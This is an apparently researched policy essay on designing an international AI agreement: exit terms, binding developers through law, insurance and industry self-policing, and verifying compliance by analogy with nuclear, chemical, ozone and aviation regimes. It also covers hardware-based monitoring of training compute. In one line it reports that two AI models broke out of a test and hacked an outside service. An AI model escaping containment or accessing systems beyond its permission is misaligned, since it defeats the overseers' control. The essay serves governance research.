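The nuclear deal with Iran failed in the opposite way, because Iran lost its reward while it was still complying. The deal exchanged limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018, with the Trump administration objecting that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear work too little and did not cover its missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Russia, China and the European governments still supported the deal, but they could not replace what Iran had lost, because foreign companies were too afraid of American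 penalties to do business there.

Any body whose main reward is American chips or American models would have the same weakness. The IAEA has partly addressed it for nuclear power. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons. An AI body could own a data centre and reserve capacity for members that comply. It would still need a supplier of new chips every few years, so the reserve would protect members from a sudden dispute but not a permanent one.

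New START shows how a member can stop cooperating without formally leaving. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, giving Western support for Ukraine as its main reason, although the war had nothing to do with how many missiles either side had. The United States then revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face the same danger from a crisis over Taiwan or trade. A well-written withdrawal clause would not help if one side stopped admitting inspectors.

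Finke compared the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, on subjects from warships to the climate. The terms mostly set out how an unhappy member may leave, and none define a success that would end the whole treaty. He thinks an agreement to limit AI needs to do both, because governments will hesitate to give up the benefits of AI without knowing when they can have them back.

His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the limit on training compute. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party leaving early would have to give four months' notice, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in 86 agreements that two other researchers had collected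 (28th percentile).

A fixed term makes signing easier for a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is, and it gives companies a date to prepare for. Finke concedes that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months getting ready to expand, and that the renewal decision would attract lobbying. His default also lets a government that wants the limit gone get its way by refusing to agree, because the agreement ends unless the parties reach agreement. If the limit instead continued for a further period unless most parties voted to end it, governments would lose that reason to hold out, though fewer might sign.

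Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, partly because states have used such clauses in disputed ways. The United States cited extraordinary events when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But a government determined to leave will probably do so even without a clause, and the others are better off if it has to give notice first. Nobody gains much if every party starts building data centres on the day of the notice, but a party that secretly started six months earlier would gain a great deal. Inspectors would therefore need full access until the notice period ends.

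The length of the notice probably matters less than what a country loses by leaving. The Montreal Protocol and the Paris climate agreement both let a country leave with a year's notice after an initial period of a few years. No country has left Montreal, but the United States has given notice under Paris twice. Part of the reason is that Montreal's obligations were cheaper. But a country that left Montreal would also have faced the ban on trade with non-parties, while the United States lost no market by leaving Paris.

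## Binding the companies as well as their governments

Arms control treaties mostly limit things that governments own. When American and Soviet leaders agreed to cut their missiles, they could order their armed forces to carry out the cuts. But a few private companies own the most capable AI systems and the records of how those systems were trained and tested, and they employ most of the people who understand them. A government that agrees to halt a training run therefore has to make a company stop it.

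Some treaties reach private companies. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws that apply its bans to everyone in the country, and OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Most of the chemistry is decades old, and a government can hire people who know it as well as the manufacturers do. By contrast, AI companies often know things about their newest models that no government knows.

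An AI body could bind companies through national laws that a treaty obliges states to pass. It could also admit companies as members with duties, or rely on commercial pressure from insurers, customers and rivals. Only a law can compel an unwilling company. Membership can begin before any parliament acts, and it brings in the people who have the technical knowledge. Commercial pressure can work even where a government does nothing, as long as somebody with money at stake can tell a careful company from a careless one.

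### Certifying states so that they regulate their companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for binding companies through national law. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. Member states would agree on minimum standards for developers and data centres, then each would write them into its own law and set up a regulator, which might license developers. The organisation would check both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, much as the Financial Action Task Force judges countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their statutes.

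Companies in a state that failed the assessment would lose business. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips. A developer there would have a reason to lobby its government for regulation, which companies seldom do.

Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well states oversee their airlines, but leaves penalties to other states. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of the standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the issuing country meets the same minimum standards.

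Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation make enforcement a condition of certification. Under most agreements, punishing a violator is voluntary and burdens the government that does it, so governments often wait for someone else to act. Under this plan, a state that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

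The plan protects commercial and military secrets because national regulators, not international inspectors, would deal with the companies. American officials would examine Anthropic's models and Chinese officials would examine DeepSeek's. That removes one of the strongest reasons for either government to refuse. But the organisation would learn about the companies only through these regulators, and a regulator that wanted to protect its country's leading developer could hide a lot.

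The plan covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence, so a government could exempt a project by taking it over. Imports are also hard to police. If a car factory in a certified state uses software that an uncertified model helped to write, inspecting the car would not reveal this. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and open-weight models are harder still.

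The United States is a bigger problem. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Several American states have their own AI laws, but no federal agency licenses frontier developers. An honest assessment in December 2026 would therefore probably fail the United States, whose companies make the strongest models. Other members would have to give up those models or lower the standard, and most would lower the standard. Certification is likely to work much better for bringing in third countries, once the United States and China have both accepted it, than for bringing in either of those two.

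A government that does want to regulate its developers can also use chips to do it. Belfield suggests letting only companies that accept oversight build up large numbers of advanced chips. A company that refused could not train its next model, whereas a fine might come a year after the model's release.

### Giving companies a seat

International bodies have included private organisations for more than a century. Each member state of the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote independently. At the International Telecommunication Union, companies pay to help write technical standards. The treaties in both cases bind only states, so the companies gained influence but took on few duties.

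An AI body could ask for more by signing contracts with developers. A company would open its models to testing and report serious incidents. In return, it would get early warnings from other members and a say in technical standards. Google could sign such a contract even if the United States stayed out.

The main weakness is that a company can leave when the duties become expensive. Its government can also overrule it, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. And companies that vote on their own rules may weaken them. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, limits this risk by dividing its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Trager and colleagues cite it as a model for preventing industry from dominating a standards body.

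### How American nuclear operators came to police one another

The best-known case of companies binding themselves followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made much the same mistake. That reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage, but nobody passed the lesson on effectively to other plants.

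A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He hired many other navy veterans, who already agreed on what a well-run reactor looked like.

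INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks watching crews work, interviewing staff and reading maintenance records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to all the chief executives at an annual meeting, so an executive whose plant scored badly has to face the others.

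They have good reason to care, because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against every plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also requires all reactor operators to contribute, now up to about $158 million per reactor, if an accident's damages exceed the plant's own liability insurance.

The utilities also own a common insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which they set up in 1980. It covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity during a long shutdown. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every operator to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident. A utility that left INPO would therefore lose its usual insurer and might have trouble keeping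 its licence.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. For years INPO used ratings and private criticism to press the plant's management, without getting lasting changes. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a damning assessment of its managers, and the two top executives soon left. INPO's detailed knowledge helped the board see that replacing the operators would not solve the problem.

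American plants ran much more reliably in the following decades, going from less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Reliability is also only a rough guide to safety. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel lining less than half an inch thick. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it in time.

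The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led operators in other countries to copy the idea. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, with regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow. American and Soviet engineers began visiting each other's plants before the Cold War ended. Practically every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant now belongs to WANO, including Chinese companies.

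WANO had less power over its members than INPO had over its own, because no common insurer or regulator backed it. Tokyo Electric was a member when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Afterwards, WANO decided to review plants more often and to examine companies' head offices. WANO's record is good evidence that companies from rival countries can share safety lessons, but weaker evidence that they can discipline one another.

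### What AI companies share with nuclear operators

AI has few major developers, just as nuclear power had few operators, and an accident at one company can affect the others. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, its competitors had signed a safety agreement at the White House. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses how an "AI Three Mile Island" would affect the whole industry's reputation.

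However, AI companies compete far more than the nuclear utilities of 1979 did. Most of those utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a reactor in Pennsylvania without competing for its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods might learn something worth billions of dollars. An accident at one AI company can also help its competitors, since customers who lose faith in one chatbot can quickly switch to another. American and Chinese companies would find it even harder to open up to each other, because Anthropic has accused teams linked to three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities.

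Reviewers of AI companies would also have less experience to draw on. INPO's first inspectors knew from the navy how a careful crew behaves. Nobody has decades of experience operating AI systems that do research by themselves, and reviewers could reward tidy paperwork because it is easier to judge than safety.

A common insurer could give AI companies a stronger financial interest in one another's safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of six companies saves $200 million a year by skipping a safety programme, and that this adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost each of the six $10 billion. The company's expected loss is $100 million a year, so it comes out ahead, but the expected loss across all six is $600 million. An insurer that covered all six against such accidents could raise that company's premium by $600 million, three times what it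 saved. The insurer could do this only if it knew the company had skipped the programme, which is why NEIL relies on INPO's inspections.

Trout proposes something close to this. He argues that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, should insure a few major AI companies against catastrophic risks. Ordinary insurers might do more harm than good, since insured companies can become less careful and insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the subject, but he doesn't expect the market to create a specialised insurer by default. He wants a legal mandate, which a developer couldn't meet through an insurer it alone owned. This form of commercial pressure would therefore still need a parliament to act.

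Insurance also can't fully price the worst outcomes. No insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, so its premiums would reflect only the losses it could pay before going bankrupt. The most dangerous projects therefore need a regulator that can stop them, as the NRC did when it shut down Peach Bottom.

### The promises of 2024 and the European code

The broadest early attempt to bind AI companies directly was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks that defined what level of risk was intolerable and explained how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

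Three of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments were Chinese: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. CAISI later judged a model from one of them to be probably the most capable open-weight system at its release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. The signatories had agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025. By that spring about a dozen had done so, but none of the Chinese signatories had, and companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

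The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties companies' voluntary promises to a law, the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed the code as an official way to comply with the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

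The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the rest of the law. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list either.

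Refusing the code does not exempt a company from the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model taken off the market. The largest fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

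The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters another way. The code has therefore become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. But the office has more legal power than it has the capacity to use. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

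The Act may also miss some important Chinese models, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 fall below its compute threshold by Epoch AI's estimates. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, but it has to notice them first.

### The White House accord

The United States has so far relied on promises without a law behind them. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It contains four steps, which the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and later reports describe. Each company is to:

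- adopt internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
- have an internal team monitor model safety;
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He suggested that the companies would watch one another. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake".

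This resembles the thinking behind INPO, but the accord lacks the parts that made INPO work. Each company picks its own auditor, and none of the accord's four steps requires it to share the results with the other five. No insurer charges more after a bad audit, and no regulator can revoke a licence. The signatories could easily fix the first problem by having all six auditors use one rating scale and present the scores to the six chief executives together. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outside assessors work inside their laboratories, so secrecy need not rule this out.

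The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even so, outsiders will be able to check by New Year whether all six companies have hired auditors, which they could not do in September.

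### Industry bodies, and where the Chinese developers are

AI companies have also set up their own standards bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This sharing resembles the part of INPO's work that might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, but the Forum does not inspect its members or publish ratings of them.

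The newer Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, is meant to make audits comparable. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply to models, infrastructure and applications. If auditors in two countries use the same criteria, a regulator in one country can rely on a test done in the other. OpenAI helped found Appia, so the companies under assessment will influence the criteria.

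| Arrangement | Companies | Major Chinese developers | If a company breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 | Z.ai and MiniMax, plus the smaller 01.AI | Public criticism |
| EU code of practice (2025) | 21, plus xAI in part | None | The AI Office can act under the AI Act |
| White House accord (2026) | 6 | None | No stated penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 by 2024 | None of those six | No public penalty |
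| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and others | None named in OpenAI's announcement | It writes criteria and does not enforce them |

Meta signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord but refused the EU code, the only one of the three that a regulator uses to judge compliance with a law. One company's choices don't prove much, but they suggest that a promise may attract many signatories only because signing commits them to little. The November 2026 Paris Call on AI safety, which Meta did not sign, adds more companies but no penalties.

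No arrangement in the table includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, covering matters such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. Chinese law also requires companies to assess and register many AI services before offering them to the public, though it has focused on the content these services produce rather than on catastrophic risks.

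The Chinese government can therefore bind its companies once it decides to, and a treaty it had ratified would probably bring them in faster than an invitation to join a group of American competitors. An AI version of WANO could still be useful before China ratifies a treaty. It could start by sharing reports of incidents that reveal little about how a company trains its models, such as a model escaping from a test.

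### Whether voluntary promises delay laws

Critics argue that voluntary promises take the place of laws. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm to Americans. A promise lets politicians claim they have dealt with a problem. After the accord, Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the matter as finished.

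Defenders reply that legislators can turn promises into law later. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote three weeks earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules and not replace them. He hopes American states will pass similar laws for Congress to adopt nationally.

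Part of the Seoul commitments has already been written into law. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had an easier task because several companies had already written such frameworks and could hardly claim that doing so was impossible. But binding rules can be undone. President Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023 and followed them with an executive order that included mandatory reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

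The nuclear industry's experience supports both sides. In 1982 Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue rules or guidance on training nuclear workers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, was already accrediting training programmes, so in 1985 the NRC chose to rely on them and issued a policy statement instead of binding rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that the policy statement did not satisfy the law. The NRC adopted a binding rule in 1993, and operators could largely meet it through INPO accreditation. The voluntary scheme delayed the binding rule by several years, but it gave the regulator a tested system to make compulsory.

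In that case Congress had already ordered the NRC to act, so the court could enforce that order. The White House accord has no such order behind it. The accord probably hasn't displaced a federal law that was about to pass, since Trump opposed one and Congress was deadlocked, but it gives opponents of a future law an argument for waiting. A treaty could address this by accepting an industry code as proof of compliance for a fixed period, such as two years, and then requiring each party to make the code's main duties binding on its developers.

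## Telling real participation from membership on paper

A government can ratify a treaty, pass every law the treaty requires and still secretly continue the activity it bans. So even a body that has recruited every major developer has to find out who is complying, and its staff can do that only if they know what a violation would look like.

### The Soviet programme and a convention without inspectors

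The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official records. It was already building Biopreparat, its secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to check for violations.

The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present that account. Some respected Western scientists found it plausible, because people can catch anthrax from meat and no outsider could investigate in the city.

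Proof of the programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. The programme was by then about sixteen years old. British and American officials confronted Moscow privately, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and American scientists were finally able to work in Sverdlovsk that year. In 1994 they showed that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, which anyone with a list of addresses and the weather records could have worked out in 1979.

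The exposure changed the convention very little. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to concerns about proprietary information. An AI treaty would meet the same objection, since an inspector who can recognise a forbidden training run can also learn how a company carries out permitted ones.

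### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked Iraq's declared nuclear fuel, and as late as November 1990 they found all of it in place. In practice they could not enter undeclared buildings, and in some of those at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

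The inspectors gained wider access only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes and admit inspectors anywhere. American intelligence agencies supplied satellite pictures, and an Iraqi defector described sites that nobody had known to bomb. On 28 June, inspectors reached a military site near Fallujah as trucks were leaving, and photographed the cargo while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium with large magnets. Within two weeks, Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

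The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War, then abandoned them as inefficient and published much of the design. Western analysts were mostly watching for newer methods. Current technical knowledge therefore has to include old techniques that a determined government might revive. In AI, a developer without the best chips might use a much larger number of older ones.

The IAEA's members took six years to complete their response. In 1992 its Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA therefore asked to visit two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused.

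In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol. It requires governments to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

The Protocol binds only governments that accept it separately. More than 140 have done so, but Iran had not when an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then visited and found Iran in violation of its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The agency could confirm a violation once told where to look, but it still struggled to find one on its own.

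### A banned gas in the air

Scientists discovered the best-documented breach of the Montreal Protocol without help from a defector or a right to enter sites. The treaty's parties had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and they reported almost none from 2006 onward. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should then have fallen faster and faster as old foam released the last of it.

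Instead, the decline slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to new emissions in the north rather than slower destruction of the gas in the atmosphere. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

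They estimated the extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and warned that changes in air movement high in the atmosphere might account for up to half. Insulation in demolished buildings also releases CFC-11, but demolition should have raised American emissions early on, and they had fallen. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

The instruments belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A separate scientific network, AGAGE, also measures the gas, but the treaty's secretariat had no stations of its own. To locate the source, researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan, which were close enough to catch plumes of pollution before they mixed with other air, and calculated where the wind had carried each plume from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and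 colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives later estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Global emissions | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase (2008–2012) | 56 | 7.2 |
| Elevated years (from 2014) | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

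Investigators on the ground reached very different conclusions about how much CFC-11 Chinese factories were using. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, obtained evidence of CFC-11 use from 18 companies in ten provinces, according to its report *We trace massive emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical to China*. China's environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them, according to China Daily. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that a ministry centre declared large-scale use "impossible". But the ministry had admitted that illegal producers typically hide their operations, according to Euronews (2018).

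Chinese officials reported seizing about 114 tonnes of CFC-11 between 2010 and the end of 2018. That total is less than 2% of the roughly 7,000 extra tonnes a year that atmospheric measurements attributed to eastern China. Seizures always understate illegal production, but a gap that wide suggests that inspectors missed most of it. Without the stations that took the measurements, other governments would have had little evidence against the official figures.

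Emissions fell soon after the discovery became public. CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, called the episode the "first known substantive violation" of the treaty and quoted Montzka as saying that the Protocol appeared to have passed a major test. But detection took about five years, from the first extra emissions to the 2018 paper. NOAA estimates that in that time manufacturers probably put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the gas into new foam, which will leak it for decades. Researchers have not identified the sources outside eastern China, because much of the world has too few monitoring stations.

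Although the treaty has universal membership and is famously successful, its members have found it hard to agree on hosting more stations, which might expose them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/1* set aside $100,000 in November 2025 to evaluate possible sites, with the voluntary participation of the countries concerned. By July 2026, experts had picked ten locations in five poorly covered regions. At a meeting that month, Saudi Arabia and India stressed that the stations must not become a policing mechanism, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on the terms for host countries, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions still do not match what governments report, and encouraged members to share measurements voluntarily.

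### Public ratings in aviation

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has routinely carried out compulsory safety audits of its members, whether or not it suspects a problem. Its auditors ask hundreds of standard questions about matters such as a country's aviation law, inspector training and airline licensing. ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers. If auditors find a serious danger that the government does not correct in time, ICAO also posts a public warning, which the industry calls a red flag.

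The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation authorities since 1992. Category 1 means an authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

A bad audit result can restrict a country's airlines for years. ICAO auditors found in January 2015 that the Thai authority was not checking airlines properly before licensing them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines within about two months. ICAO posted a red flag in June, and the FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2 in December. ICAO removed its flag in October 2017, but Thailand did not regain Category 1 until April 2025. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023,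 so its airlines could not add American routes while travel was recovering from the pandemic.

These ratings measure how a regulator works, but a regulator with good procedures can still miss a danger. The United States scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, yet the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding a flight-control system that Boeing knew far more about. That system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI body that rated countries on their laws, budgets and procedures could likewise give a high score to a regulator that believes whatever AI developers report.

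### What outsiders can see of AI development

Outsiders can observe, to some extent, the chips, buildings and electricity that a training run needs, but the run releases no distinctive gas that a station in another country could detect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could count the chips where they are made. Satellites can photograph data centres, and infrared cameras can pick up their heat.

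Electricity use reveals large sites much better than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what 120 American homes use. A data centre drawing a gigawatt uses more than 6,000 times as much. Even at that size, electricity use does not show what the chips are doing, because climate simulations and financial modelling also draw a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

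Most of what a treaty would limit happens inside data centres, and developers supply the figures on it. The EU's AI Act and the American reporting order that President Trump revoked both relied on companies to report their own training compute, and Britain's testing arrangements are voluntary. According to Ansari, none of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical way to check that reported figures are accurate or that companies have disclosed all their large runs.

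An inspector could at least compare the report with the hardware. Suppose a company with 20,000 top-end chips reports that its largest training run used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. At ordinary efficiency, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the declared run accounts for less than 4% of their annual capacity. The company may have used the remaining capacity to answer customers' questions, but that capacity is also enough for an undeclared run many times larger than the declared one.

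A company could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and accurately report only a smaller model, below the threshold, trained on its outputs. An inspector who examined only the product on sale would miss the teacher model, much as the IAEA's staff at Tuwaitha counted the declared fuel correctly while the important work went on in other buildings. Companies can also split a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small part. A company could theoretically split BLOOM's training into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

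### How ready the independent checks are

Ansari examined twenty ways of using hardware to monitor AI developers, verify their claims or enforce limits, and rated each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published work, and secret government projects may be further along. The table shows a selection of the ratings.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness |
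|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips a site contains and how it is run | Deployable now |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Whether a chip is in the declared region | Near-term |
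| Compute meter on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a run matched its description | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Whether every required government agreed to a run | Speculative |

Most checks that work today suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies. Rival governments need checks that work without trust, and most of those are years away. Physical inspection is the exception, but its readiness rating covers only the technology. The inspectors in Iraq could use existing cameras and vehicles, but they also needed a Security Council resolution, which came only after a war.

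Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. These classifiers have reached 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but that figure could be misleading because nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, if ten out of 1,000 data centres were secretly training models, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of them and about 50 innocent ones. Inspectors could then visit about 60 sites instead of 1,000, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of secret training.

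Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network could expose smuggled chips, but it could not show what a chip in the right country is computing.

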